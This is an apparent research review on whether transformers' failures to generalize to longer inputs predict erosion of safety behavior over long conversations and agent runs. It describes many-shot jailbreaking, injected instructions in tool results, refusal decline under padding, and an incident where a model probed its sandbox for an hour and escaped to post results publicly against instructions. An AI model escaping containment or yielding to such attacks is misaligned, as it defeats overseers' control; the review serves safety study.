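# Whether length-generalization failures predict erosion of values over long contexts and agent runs

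## What is being compared, and what a prediction would have to show

In machine learning, length generalization is the ability to perform a learned task correctly on inputs longer than any in the training data. Neural networks often lack it. A network that adds short numbers almost without error can fail on longer ones, even though the procedure is the same.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have a weakness that looks similar. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests, keep within a user's constraints and pursue the goal a user sets, but this behavior sometimes gets worse late in a long conversation or many hours into autonomous work. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT might offer a hotline number when a user first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards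 should have prevented.

Erosion of values here means any decline, as length increases, in behavior that training should have made reliable, whatever the cause. If failures of length generalization predicted erosion, safety researchers would have a convenient warning sign, because long sums are easy to test, have exact answers and involve nothing dangerous. But two length curves (plots of some behavior against the length of the input or run) can both slope downward for unrelated reasons, so their similarity alone is weak evidence that one failure predicts the other.

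### How a model handles a long text

A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces the next one. It then adds that token to the sequence and repeats. The sequence it reads is its context, and the context window is the maximum length of that context. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), context windows were about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, the size of a long essay, and some models had windows of a million tokens or more a year later.

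Most current models are transformers or contain transformer layers, whose central operation is attention. At each token, the model scores the earlier tokens for relevance, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and draws information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. Because the total is fixed, each irrelevant token can slightly reduce the weight on the relevant ones.

Attention on its own ignores word order, so designers add a position encoding, a signal of each token's position. A common one, rotary position embedding, rotates the numbers that represent a token by angles that grow with its position, so that a comparison between two tokens depends on how far apart they are. The model has had no practice comparing tokens at distances that never came up in training. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models, calls rotary embeddings a known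 hurdle to extending the context beyond the training length.

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in a large body of text, and later stages of training teach it to follow instructions and use tools. Safety training is the part that demonstrates or rewards honesty, respect for limits and refusing to do harm. All of these stages change the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. In-context learning is when a model adapts to patterns in its prompt, such as a series of worked examples. It doesn't change the weights, and its effects disappear along with the prompt.

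In an agent run, the model takes actions as well as giving answers. It calls a tool such as a search engine or a command line, reads the result and decides what to do next. The calls and results accumulate in its context.

### From 16 digits to 32

Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, trained small six-layer transformers to add numbers of up to 16 digits. They wrote the digits in reverse, which lets a model start with the units and carry forward, and counted an answer as correct only if it matched exactly. Models trained only on this task failed beyond 16 digits. A 32-digit sum uses the same carrying rule as a 16-digit one, but the models did not keep applying it.

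*On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) says that accuracy typically plunges from near-perfect to guessing as inputs get longer. It concludes that a network that had really learned addition from 16-digit examples would also get 100 or 1,000 digits right, so a network that fails at those lengths never understood addition. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) notes that ordinary transformers still struggle to extend even binary addition to longer inputs unless the input includes explicit hints about which digit is which.

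Extending that conclusion from addition to safety is shaky, because addition has a single right answer at every length, whereas a long conversation can contain new facts that properly change what the model should do. If the conclusion did extend to safety, it would be alarming, because a model that refuses a harmful request at 1,000 tokens and complies at 100,000 would never have had the value, only a habit that happened to fit short conversations.

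### Three quantities that go by the name of length

In arithmetic, more digits mean more tokens and more steps, so it seldom matters which of these a researcher calls length. In safety research, the numbers of tokens, steps and prompt examples can vary separately.

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, varied the number of tokens in the context while keeping the task the same. They took harmful and harmless agent tasks from AgentHarm, a standard test, and added 1,000 to 200,000 tokens of random text, fiction, encyclopedia articles or descriptions of other tasks.

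To study many-shot jailbreaking, Anthropic researchers filled prompts with varying numbers of invented dialogues, up to 256, in which an assistant readily answers harmful questions, and then asked a harmful question of their own. The model still refused after a handful of dialogues but answered after enough of them. Adding dialogues also made the prompt longer, so separating the effect of the examples from the effect of length requires a second prompt of the same length with harmless content.

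Steps are what accumulate in an agent run. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes models whose work may unfold over hours, days or even weeks, and observes that persistence gives them more opportunities for unwanted actions. Simple arithmetic shows how much this can matter. If a model has the same small probability *p* of breaking a rule at every step, independently of the other steps, the probability of at least one violation in *n* steps is

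1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* at 0.1 percent, the chance of at least one violation is 1 percent after 10 steps, about 10 percent after 100 and 63 percent after 1,000, even though the model is as well behaved at step 1,000 as it was at step 1. To detect a real decline, researchers need the hazard rate, the chance of a first violation at the next opportunity given none so far, which stays at 0.1 percent in this example.

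An incident at OpenAI shows how hard the two are to separate in practice. The company had told a model to post its results only to Slack, a messaging service. The model spent an hour looking for a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment that should have contained it, then found one and posted the results on a public website. Earlier models had given up. The hour gave this model many chances to find a hole, but it already differed from the earlier models in its willingness to keep trying after the first block. Comparing it with them mixes the length of the run with a difference in disposition.

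### Long texts, short safety lessons

A model can have trained on 200,000-token contexts for one purpose but not for another. NVIDIA's unusually detailed training recipes show how this happens. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that the long-context phase of pretraining used sequences of 1,048,576 tokens in 92 percent of its iterations, and that fine-tuning then used sequences of up to 515,000. For the newer models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the fine-tuning maximum is 524,288. Much of the data in these long sequences trains search and reasoning. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes one method, which joins related documents until they reach 128,000, 256,000 or 512,000 tokens and then adds questions whose answers are scattered across them.

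The safety data in these recipes looks quite different. Ultra's safety set has about 135,000 samples, each a prompt paired with a response. Of these, 45,000 are in English and the rest are translations into six languages. Many of the prompts come from existing collections of harmful requests and common jailbreaks. A separate set for agents does include tools, but its examples are short. The user makes a harmless request, the model calls a tool to read something, and the returned text, such as a support ticket or a résumé, contains a hidden malicious instruction.

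Sequence length can be a misleading measure of conversation length because trainers save computation by packing many separate conversations end to end into one sequence. A safety exchange in a half-million-token sequence may be only a few hundred tokens long.

The safety examples whose lengths researchers report are short. The records in *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), which adds safety reasoning to a model before its final training, average 540 to 580 tokens. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses single questions with single answers and cuts every example at 2,048 tokens. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes experiments with about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant passing up a tempting chance to misbehave. They total 30 million tokens, or about 3,000 per transcript. General instruction data can be just as short. *When Long Helps Short*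 (2025) reports averages of 568 and 1,759 tokens for two such collections, against roughly 9,000 to 79,000 for three designed for long contexts.

Some safety training does use longer texts. *AprielGuard* (2025) presents a guardrail, a separate model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, trained on texts of up to 32,000 tokens. *LongSafety* (2024) introduced a dataset for safety training on long contexts. Ultra's reinforcement learning, in which a model practices and receives rewards, also covers safety and allows outputs of up to 64,000 tokens, but that limit applies to all tasks and is probably far longer than a typical refusal. On the public evidence, the usual safety example is still hundreds of times shorter than the longest text a model trains on. Most of that evidence comes from open models and research prototypes, and the leading commercial models may differ.

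Length is also confounded with setting. Kutasov and colleagues write that when Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of its environments for teaching harmlessness were chats without tools, which had been enough for chatbots but was not enough for agents. Adding tool definitions to those chats improved behavior in agent tests, even though the model never needed the tools. A model that misbehaves late in an agent run may therefore be reacting to an unfamiliar setting, and it might have done the same on the first step.

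A model whose safety training uses only short examples may still benefit from handling long texts for other purposes, though addition experiments hint that this depends partly on the other task. When Cai and colleagues trained addition at 16 digits together with a related task at 32, such as marking where the carries fall, addition began to work beyond 16 digits, at least in some training runs. It did not when the 32-digit task was merely to copy the first number, so exposure to long inputs was not sufficient by itself. They also fine-tuned a small language model from successive pretraining checkpoints and found that later checkpoints generalized better to adding longer numbers, so general experience with language seems to carry over somewhat.

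We can't tell from this whether refusing a harmful request is "related" to answering questions about long documents. *LongSafety* (2025), a benchmark also called by that name, gives some reason to doubt that it is. Most of the 16 models tested gave safe answers to fewer than 55 percent of its long-context tasks, and safety on short contexts was a poor predictor of safety on long ones.

### Three ways safe behavior can fall

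Suppose a user tells an agent at the start never to delete files, and 150,000 tokens later it deletes some.

The model may have failed to retrieve the rule from its context. OpenAI says its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. A refusal learned in safety training doesn't depend on an instruction in the context, but the model must still identify what makes a request harmful, and the remark that reveals this may be much earlier in the context. OpenAI has since tried giving ChatGPT short summaries of earlier safety-relevant context. It reports that with GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses improved by 52 percent in cases of possible harm to others and by 39 percent in cases of suicide and self-harm.

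A model may also break a rule that is clearly present in its context because something else there outweighs it. In many-shot jailbreaking, that can be 256 examples of bad behavior, but the influence can be subtler. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a fictional scenario when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. They think the model partly stopped acting as the character that safety training had shaped and reverted to how AIs behave in its pretraining text.

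A model may also refuse fewer harmful tasks over a long context because it has become worse at everything. In tests by Hadeliya and colleagues, 200,000 tokens of padding reduced GPT-4.1-nano's success on harmless tasks from 80 to 40 percent and Grok 4 Fast's to zero. Grok 4 Fast also refused far fewer harmful tasks than the roughly 80 percent it had refused without padding. It would be odd to attribute that drop to a change in values when the model could no longer complete harmless tasks.

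A model's values show in what it chooses when it has the relevant facts and is able to act either way. A model that has lost track of the rule lacks the facts, and a model in general decline lacks the ability. When the model has both but the context outweighs the rule, the failure can most reasonably be called a change in values. Even this is disputable, because the weights have not changed and a fresh conversation brings back the old behavior. One could argue that the model was always disposed to refuse unless the context showed an assistant complying, and that short tests never included such a context.

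The user has lost the files either way, but the two failures need different fixes. Repeating the instruction may be enough for a model that lost it, but may do little for one that still had it and went against it.

### Three claims of rising strength

The weakest claim worth testing is that the two failures share a cause. For instance, attention spread over too much text might make a model lose a digit in a long sum and an instruction in a long conversation. The claim could be true but of little practical use if the shared cause explains only a small part of the failures.

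It would be more useful to an evaluator if models that do worse at length generalization also showed more erosion. But this correlation could arise simply because better models tend to be better at many things. A fair test would therefore compare how much each model's performance falls as length grows, not how well it starts out. It would also check whether the addition score improves predictions of erosion based on general ability alone.

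A prediction would also have to get the direction of the change right, and the padding experiments are discouraging on this point. As GPT-4.1-nano deteriorated, its refusals of harmful tasks rose from about 5 to about 40 percent, while those of Grok 4 Fast fell. Both models were visibly failing at long context lengths, so a test of length generalization could have flagged both, but it would not have shown which was about to become more compliant. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered the extra refusals, which makes the refusal rate a doubtful measure.

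The strongest claim is that a fix for one failure also fixes the other. The closest evidence comes from OpenAI, which trained its long-running model to remember instructions better, and the resulting model stayed aligned through longer runs. This is encouraging, but OpenAI gives no figures for the effect, and remembering an instruction is already a large part of obeying it. A direct test would take a change known to help with long sums, such as a different position encoding, build it into a language model, and check whether safe behavior lasts longer without improving on short inputs.

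### What each explanation predicts

Four explanations recur in this field. Dilution is the loss caused by the relevant text becoming a smaller share of the context. Unfamiliar positions are places or distances in the text that the model did not see in training, or did not see for the behavior in question. In-context learning makes the model continue whatever pattern of behavior is in the context, including its own past mistakes. Accumulated chances make at least one failure more likely over many steps, even if the risk at each step is constant. The table shows what each explanation, acting alone, would predict for the chance of safe behavior at the *next* decision.

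| Explanation | Add neutral text | Restate the rule at the end | Fill the context with bad examples | Replace past errors with correct steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution | Falls as the relevant share shrinks | Recovers, at least in part | Falls about as much as with neutral text of equal length | No change |
| Unfamiliar positions | Falls once the text outgrows the familiar range | Recovers if distance from the rule was the trouble; no change if total length was | Falls about as much as with neutral text of equal length | No change |
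| In-context learning | Little change | Recovers somewhat, less so the more bad examples there are | Falls much further than with neutral text, and further with more examples | Recovers |
| Accumulated chances | No change | No change | No change | No change |

Restating the rule is the easiest of these experiments but the least informative, because it could help under three of the four explanations. Adding bad examples is more informative, as long as the researcher also runs neutral text of the same length. Replacing past errors is the most specific test of in-context learning. NVIDIA already trains against this problem in ordinary chat. Some of Ultra's training conversations contain mediocre earlier replies from the assistant, and the model learns only from the good final one.

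Adding neutral text dilutes the relevant text and also introduces unfamiliar positions, so a test that only adds neutral text cannot separate the two effects. To separate them, the researcher has to lengthen the context while keeping the relevant text's share of it constant. Any loss that remains is an effect of absolute length.

Dilution and unfamiliar positions are also the two explanations that apply directly to a 32-digit sum, where attention is spread over more digits and some of them are in positions that held no digit in training. Evidence for either explanation in safety tests would support a common cause. If erosion comes mainly from bad examples, there is little reason to expect a model's score on long addition to predict it, because a single sum contains no badly behaved assistant to imitate. Long calculations in which a model rereads its own wrong intermediate steps are a partial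 exception, because an early error can cause later ones in arithmetic too.

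## Measuring how a learned algorithm fails on longer inputs

To test length generalization, researchers train a model on short examples of a task with known right answers, then test it on longer ones. In a typical study, *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023), Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues trained small transformers on ten tasks, including addition, sorting and copying. For most tasks, the training inputs had 1 to 20 items and the test inputs had up to 40. They counted an answer as correct only if it matched the right one exactly. They ran each experiment with three random seeds, which set a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples.

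This sounds routine, but every choice in the procedure can change the result.

### How the test can mislead

Whether a model generalizes to longer inputs may depend on the length of its training examples. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments from 2021 in which training on 15-digit sums was not enough for 20-digit sums, even in models with 3 billion parameters. Training on 30-digit sums, however, was enough for 60-digit sums. A researcher who had tested training lengths only up to 15 digits would have concluded that such models could not extend addition to longer numbers.

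Length also needs a definition, because a model can fail to generalize even when the number of tokens stays the same. *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (Anil, Wu et al., 2022) studied parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an even or an odd number of ones. In one version of the task, every string had 30 bits and only the number of ones changed. After training on strings with 10 to 20 ones, the model was perfect within that range and no better than chance outside it.

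How far to test beyond the training length is a judgment call. Testing at twice the training length is common, but a model that passes there can still fail at five times the training length. Some researchers therefore test further. *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) reports parity experiments with training lengths of up to 40 and test lengths of up to 200.

Exact-match scoring can make steady per-digit accuracy look like a collapse as answers get longer. If a model gets each digit right 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, it will get about 85 percent of 16-digit answers entirely right but only 37 percent of 100-digit answers. Accuracy on yes-or-no tasks can mislead in a different way, because guessing is right half the time. In the 30-bit parity test, the model tended to answer according to whether zeros or ones were more common. Its accuracy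 outside the training range therefore swung between zero and nearly 100 percent as the number of ones changed, so someone who tested only a few counts of ones could have reported either extreme.

Three seeds may be too few. Anil and colleagues found that models with the same architecture, the same data and about the same error on familiar lengths could perform very differently on longer strings because of the learning rate or the number of examples per training step. An evaluator therefore can't infer how well a model handles longer inputs from its ordinary test score. If researchers adjust the settings until a model does well at 100 tokens, its score at 100 is no longer an independent test, and they need a set of still longer inputs that they haven't used for tuning.

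### What the early experiments found

Anil and colleagues tested whether scale would solve the problem by fine-tuning four versions of LaMDA, a Google language model, with between 244 million and 64 billion parameters. For parity, the training strings had 10 to 21 bits and the test strings had 3 to 40. A second task was to find the final value of a variable in a short computer program, with 3 to 8 lines in training and up to 19 in testing. The models were near perfect at the training lengths but got worse quickly beyond them, and model size made little difference.

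The evidence suggested that the models took a shortcut by counting all the 1s at once and learning which counts went with which answer. Learning that 18 is "even" and 19 is "odd" in this way doesn't give a model the answer for 25. The procedure that works at any length is to read the bits from left to right and flip the answer at each 1.

A model fine-tuned to write out its intermediate steps, on what researchers call a scratchpad, still failed on long strings. Even the early steps went wrong, although the model had practiced them many times on shorter strings. The extra bits disrupted the model's work before it reached them, so an accumulation of small errors could not fully explain the failure. Padding the training strings so that the number of tokens and the relevant distances matched improved results but did not eliminate the problem.

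Showing a large model a few worked examples with scratchpads in its prompt helped most. In one experiment that combined such examples with fine-tuning, the error rate per step (the hazard rate, in the terms used for agent runs) stayed roughly constant as the scratchpad grew.

Kazemnejad and colleagues compared four common position encodings with no encoding at all, and having none worked best overall. Models without an encoding can still work out the order of tokens because each token attends only to earlier ones. Rotary embeddings, the common scheme described earlier, were among the worst at longer lengths. However, each model was small and learned a single task, so the ranking may not hold for a large language model.

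### A rule for which tasks generalize

Results also varied from task to task in ways that looked arbitrary. For example, transformers could learn to copy long strings without repeated words but struggled once words repeated. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proposed that a transformer should generalize to longer inputs if a program in a restricted language called C-RASP can solve the task. This rule explains many of the differences between tasks.

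C-RASP programs mostly count. At each position in a string, a program can count the earlier positions that meet some condition, add or subtract counts, compare them, and combine the results with "and" and "not." It can use position only by looking back a fixed distance or by following a repeating pattern, such as every third token. Attention is well suited to counting because a weighted average over earlier tokens is close to a count divided by a total, and the same averaging applies to a string of any length.

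The following program checks whether a string of a's and b's contains "ab".

1. At each position, check whether the previous letter is an a.
2. Mark the position if the current letter is a b and the previous one is an a.
3. Count the marks so far.
4. At the end, answer yes if the count is at least one.

In the string *baabb*, only the fourth letter gets a mark, so the count is one and the answer is yes. The same four steps work on strings of any length.

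Suppose the strings can also contain a third letter, e, which means "ignore this," and the task is to decide whether the last letter other than e is a b. The answer is yes for *abeee* and no for *baeee*, but both strings contain one a, one b and three e's, so simple counts can't tell them apart. Looking back two letters doesn't help either, because those letters are all e's. A program can separate these two strings by also counting the b's that come after an a. But the more times a string switches between a and b, the more such counts the program needs, and Huang and colleagues prove that no single program works for every string. Parity has no C-RASP program either.

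A stronger theorem covers long addition and copying arbitrary strings. Suppose one person holds the first half of the input, another holds the second half, and the second person has to reproduce what the transformer computes on the second half. For the restricted class of transformers in the theory, the first person needs to send only an amount of information that grows with the logarithm of the input length, so going from a thousand tokens to a million doubles it. Checking that a copy is correct requires far more information, because every letter matters. A transformer that copies or adds longer and longer inputs must therefore keep growing in layers, weight size, numerical precision or some similar respect.

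The positive half of the theory has also been proved, but for an idealized learner. This learner is trained on every input up to half its context length and picks nearly the simplest transformer that fits them all. "Simple" here means few layers, small weights, low precision and little attention between distant positions. If a C-RASP program exists for the task, the simplicity requirement leaves only finitely many candidate algorithms. Each wrong one makes a mistake at some finite length, so once the training inputs are long enough to expose every wrong algorithm, only correct ones remain. These also work on the longer inputs, up to the full context length, that were not in training.

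Huang and colleagues tested the theory in real training, which is messier. They trained models on inputs of up to 50 tokens, tuned their settings on lengths up to 100, and tested on lengths of 101 to 150. On eight algorithmic tasks, the models succeeded and failed where the theory predicted. For 17 simple formal languages from earlier research, they found programs for 13 and proved that none existed for the other four. Models generalized on the 13 and failed on the four. This is an impressive record for a rule based only on the task. However, each model was trained from scratch on one task, with learned position encodings or none, and the theory does not cover rotary embeddings.

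*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines a case where a C-RASP program exists but models still fail to generalize. If a string may contain at most 50 a's, a program can compute parity by listing the even numbers up to 50. The explanation for the failure is that the program gets longer as the limit rises, and the number of training examples that guarantees success can grow exponentially with the program's length. Models generalized almost perfectly when checking whether a string has more than 50 a's, which takes a very short program. The exponential figure is an upper bound, so it fits the failures but doesn't prove that bounded parity needs that many examples. The practical rule for expecting generalization is that a short program should exist.

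### How long is long enough?

Huang and colleagues guarantee success on longer inputs once training inputs are long enough, but they don't say how long that is. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, gave the first bounds on that length for transformers with one or two layers. They argue that a short string can often stand in for a long one. For any long string, they construct a short string on which both the trained model and the correct solution behave almost as they do on the long string, for example by keeping the proportions of the different tokens the same. If the model is right on the short string, it must be nearly right on the long one.

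For one-layer models, the required training length grows no faster than

*L*² Δ⁷ |Σ|⁶ τ² / ε²,

provided that the training inputs also exceed a minimum that depends on numerical precision. Here *L* measures the size of the weights, Δ is the period of any repeating position pattern, |Σ| is the number of distinct tokens, τ is how far back the model looks by position, and ε is the error one will tolerate. Halving the tolerated error quadruples the bound. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the |Σ|⁶ term alone is 10³⁰, so nobody could use the formula to plan the training of a language model. Its value lies in showing what makes a task demanding. In experiments on small synthetic tasks, the error rose with test length and then leveled off, at a lower level when training inputs were longer and at a higher one when the task was more complex.

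The proof for average error requires long inputs to be statistically similar to short ones. Izzo and colleagues point out that if some tokens appear only in long inputs, no training length can be enough, because those tokens could first appear in slightly longer inputs.

Yang and colleagues proved that no general method can compute a similar bound for models with two or more layers, although *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) had derived one for some restricted two-layer C-RASP programs. For any equation in whole numbers, their proof constructs a C-RASP program that accepts some string exactly when the equation has a solution. Their slides give the example *x*⁴ + *y*⁴ + *z*⁴ = *w*⁴, whose smallest solution in positive numbers is 95,800, 217,519, 414,560 and 422,481. The matching string contains each letter that many times, so it has more than 1.1 million letters. The program rejects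 every shorter string, so a learner that saw only those could not distinguish it from a program that rejects everything. If a computer could calculate a safe training length for every program, it could also decide whether any such equation has a solution by checking all strings up to that length. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for every equation.

Yang and colleagues found that a bound does exist for transformers that use fixed-precision numbers throughout, as real computers do. In the worst case, it is exponential in the size of the program. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) also accounts for the number of training examples. In its theory, each task has a threshold length, *C*, and no number of examples shorter than *C* guarantees success. At length *C*, the required number is multiplied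 by *s*ᶜ, where *s* is the number of distinct tokens, because very few random strings of that length reveal the behavior that matters. At *s* times that length, the multiplier is at most 2. With two tokens and a threshold of 20, doubling the length of the examples cuts the multiplier from about a million to at most 2.

Henry and colleagues ran experiments with ten seeds and tested at five times the training length. They found the same pattern on three families of tasks, and training on longer examples often worked better than training on the same number of tokens split among many short ones. They acknowledge that the theory does not yet give realistic numbers for actual models, and they left out position encodings.

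### Overfitting to a length

The theory identifies which tasks a transformer can extend to longer inputs but explains little about how ordinary training weakens that ability. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026) suspected overfitting, in which a model fits its training data so closely that it does worse on other data. They trained a 400-million-parameter transformer on texts of 2,000 tokens and tested it during training on texts of 4,000 to 8,000. Performance on these longer texts peaked after 12,000 to 28,000 training steps and then declined. Weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks a model's weights during training, made the decline worse. Without it, the peak was later and higher, but the score still fell by almost half by the end of training.

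This seems to conflict with Cai and colleagues' finding that later checkpoints of a language model were better at learning to add longer numbers, but the two tests differ. A 32-digit sum is longer than the training sums but well within the length of the model's pretraining texts, whereas an 8,000-token text is longer than anything Vasylenko's model was trained on. More pretraining could plausibly help in the first case and hurt in the second.

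Vasylenko and colleagues tried dropout as a remedy. Dropout sets randomly chosen values inside the network to zero during training so that the model can't depend too heavily on any of them. Earlier work had found that it made models worse at extending addition to longer inputs. Vasylenko and colleagues attribute this to dropout's usual placement just before a normalization step, whose rescaling makes the network's internal signals differ between training and use. Placing dropout after normalization removes most of the mismatch.

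They then applied the corrected version to SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter language model with a 4,000-token training length, after changing some of its attention layers to use only nearby text. With dropout, the model always found one fact hidden in filler, even in 256,000 tokens, whereas without dropout it failed at 8,000. On RULER, a broader set of long-text tasks, the model with dropout scored 74 at 4,000 tokens, compared with about 83 without dropout, and its score fell to 51 at 8,000 and 26 at 32,000.

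Dropout also helped Mamba2, a model that doesn't use attention, so spreading attention over more tokens can't be the only reason for failures on long inputs. Dropout is a convenient candidate for testing whether a fix for length generalization also preserves safe behavior, because researchers can add it to an existing model with modest further training.

### Repairing a long run from the inside

Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, studied what breaks inside looped transformers, which run the same few layers repeatedly so that a longer problem can get more computation. In their main task, the model started from an item in an invented network and followed a list of relations from one item to the next, as one might go from a person to her employer and then to the employer's city. The models trained on inputs of up to 12 tokens and learned only from the final answer.

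In one of the two designs Liang and colleagues studied, the model kept its current item at a fixed place, the token where it would give the answer. On each loop it applied the next relation and updated the item. This still worked at 15 tokens but failed at 30. To find out why, the researchers ran a 30-token problem and, separately, just its first 20 tokens. At a given loop, both runs should hold the same item. The researchers copied the internal state at the answer token from the shorter run into the longer one and changed nothing else. The longer run's accuracy on the next step rose from 5.5 to 83.6 percent, averaged over relations 12 to 19.

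In the longer run, the model could therefore still read and apply its relations, but it had lost a usable record of where it was, at steps it handled well in the shorter run. Both runs had completed the same number of steps, so the extra tokens must have caused the failure, even though the model didn't need them yet. Untrained position encodings can't be responsible, because these models have no position encodings. Attention spread over more tokens is an obvious candidate, but copying the state doesn't identify how the failure occurred.

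The other design passed the current item along the sequence. Liang and colleagues found that the internal state of a model with this design can contain information that the model can't use. After a few extra loops, they could still read the correct item from the state 97 percent of the time, but the model's average score for the correct next step had fallen from 0.65 to 0.04. Adding the same adjustment to the state, whatever the item, raised the score to 0.70.

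These experiments complicate the earlier distinction between a model that has lost a rule and one that still has it but acts against it. Suppose researchers find that an agent's internal state still represents "never delete files" when it deletes some. Something may have outweighed the rule, or the rule may have been there in a form that the rest of the computation could no longer use. However, the experiments used tiny, three-layer models, and nobody has shown the same effect for a safety rule in a language model.

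### One model, many length curves

A small change to a task can determine whether a model generalizes to longer inputs. Liang and colleagues also trained models to multiply and add repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed number. The design that stored its item at the answer token generalized to longer inputs when the divisor was 30 but failed when it was 29. Because 29 is prime, every step preserves differences that may affect the answer, whereas with 30 some differences disappear, so the model can track less. In some of the easier versions, models answered long inputs correctly without clear signs of the intended intermediate steps. Success on longer inputs is therefore weaker evidence that a model has learned the real procedure than the argument about 1,000-digit addition in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* suggests.

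Length robustness also varied by task in a language model, SmolLM3 with dropout. At 32,000 tokens, it was perfect at finding a hidden fact but scored 26 on the broader test. An evaluator therefore can't measure a model's length robustness on long sums and assume the result applies to other tasks. A useful warning test would have to resemble the safety behavior in the features that determine whether performance generalizes to longer inputs.

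This table's comparisons between safe behavior and the tasks that generalize to longer inputs are inferences from the theory of Huang and colleagues and the counting results of Zetzsche and colleagues. Neither group studied safety.

| Behavior | Task it resembles | Expected on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse if the context contains a harmful request | Has "ab" appeared anywhere? | Holds |
| Stop after sending a fixed number of emails | Are there more than *k* a's? | Holds |
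| Obey a permission that the user has repeatedly granted and withdrawn | Is the last letter other than e a b? | Fails |
| Repeat a long list of instructions word for word | Copying text with repeated words | Fails |

On this reading, a plain refusal or a permanent rule is among the easier behaviors to extend to longer inputs, and long addition is a poor proxy for either. Rules that change are harder, because although a single withdrawn permission makes the required program only slightly longer, no short program can handle a permission that the user changes dozens of times.

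There are good reasons to doubt even the optimistic rows. Recognizing a harmful request is much harder than spotting two adjacent letters, and a pretrained language model differs in many ways from a small transformer that has learned one task. The theory also guarantees success only when training inputs are long enough, while most of the safety examples described earlier are short. Long conversations also contain things that short ones don't, such as trust that builds gradually or hundreds of tool results. Izzo and colleagues say no training length can be enough in that situation.

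Still, the comparison leads to a testable prediction. Researchers could give a model a permanent rule in one set of long conversations and a frequently revised rule in another, keeping the number of tokens and the distance between the latest statement of the rule and the request the same. If the theory carries over, obedience to the revised rule should fall faster as the number of revisions grows. If obedience to both rules declines equally, the difficulty of the underlying algorithm probably doesn't cause the decline.

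## Measuring how safety behavior changes as the context grows

Researchers can test addition at greater lengths by writing longer sums, but they can't test refusal by making the refusal longer. They have to add other material to the context, decide where to put the request, and choose which change in the model's behavior counts as a loss of safety. These choices can reverse the result. In one experiment described below, Grok 4 Fast refused less often as the context grew but also completed less harmful work, so it became less safe by the first measure and safer by the second.

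### Filler, position and score

Random tokens are the easiest filler to control. A researcher can produce any number of them, and they contain no hints about the task or arguments that could sway the model. But ordinary users don't send 100,000 random tokens, so a model may be reacting to their strangeness as well as their number. Unrelated prose, such as fiction, is closer to what models read in pretraining. Prose on the subject of the request is closer to real use, since people often paste in documents and ask about them, but its content can affect the answer. When Hadeliya and colleagues padded agent tasks with encyclopedia articles and textbook passages, they had to avoid text that might help the agent with a task or, in categories such as fraud, make it more likely to refuse.

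The fourth filler, descriptions of other tasks, tests whether an agent can keep to its own task when surrounded by similar material. The agent was instructed in the prompt to ignore these other tasks. But some of them were harmful, so an agent might refuse because of the filler.

Filling the context with real conversation is the most realistic test, but the results are the hardest to interpret because what the user reveals and asks for also changes as the conversation gets longer.

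Placing filler before the request simulates a long history with the request at the end. Placing it after the request simulates a user who sets a task and then pastes in a lot of material, which separates the request from the model's response. Testing both orders helps separate the effect of distance from the request from the effect of total context length.

A refusal rate is easy to compute and measures something close to what safety training teaches, but it doesn't show whether an agent that fails to refuse can do any damage. A harm score shows this, for example by checking whether the agent called the right tools in the right order. But the score can also fall because the agent has become incompetent, so the researcher needs harmless tasks of similar difficulty to measure competence separately.

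### AgentHarm at 200,000 tokens

Hadeliya and colleagues used all three scores. AgentHarm's public test set has 44 tasks in eight categories, including fraud and disinformation, and uses simulated tools. Of the four versions of each task, the researchers chose the easiest, which names the first tool to call and gives step-by-step instructions. All four models could handle this version without padding, so the researchers could attribute later failures to the padding. The table gives the results for random tokens placed after the task.

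| Model | Advertised window (tokens) | Refusals of harmful tasks | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million | Rise from about 5% to about 40% | Falls from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | Fall from about 80% to either 10% or 40% | Falls to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | Dip slightly, then jump near the window's limit | Falls by 10 points |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 | Stay very high up to 150,000 tokens | Stable to 10,000 tokens; no longer tests |

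The two figures for Grok 4 Fast come from a contradiction in the paper. In the abstract, its refusal rate drops to about 10 percent at 200,000 tokens. In the results section, the rate halves, which would put it at about 40 percent. Refusals fall in both versions, so the direction is reasonably safe, but the size of the fall isn't reliable enough to quote without checking the underlying data. The DeepSeek result is also odd, because a model with a 128,000-token window can't read 200,000 tokens as counted by its own tokenizer. Either the two figures count tokens differently or something cut the input short.

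GPT-5's steady refusals are the most encouraging result, but without long-context tests on harmless tasks, we can't tell whether the model still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones at 150,000 tokens.

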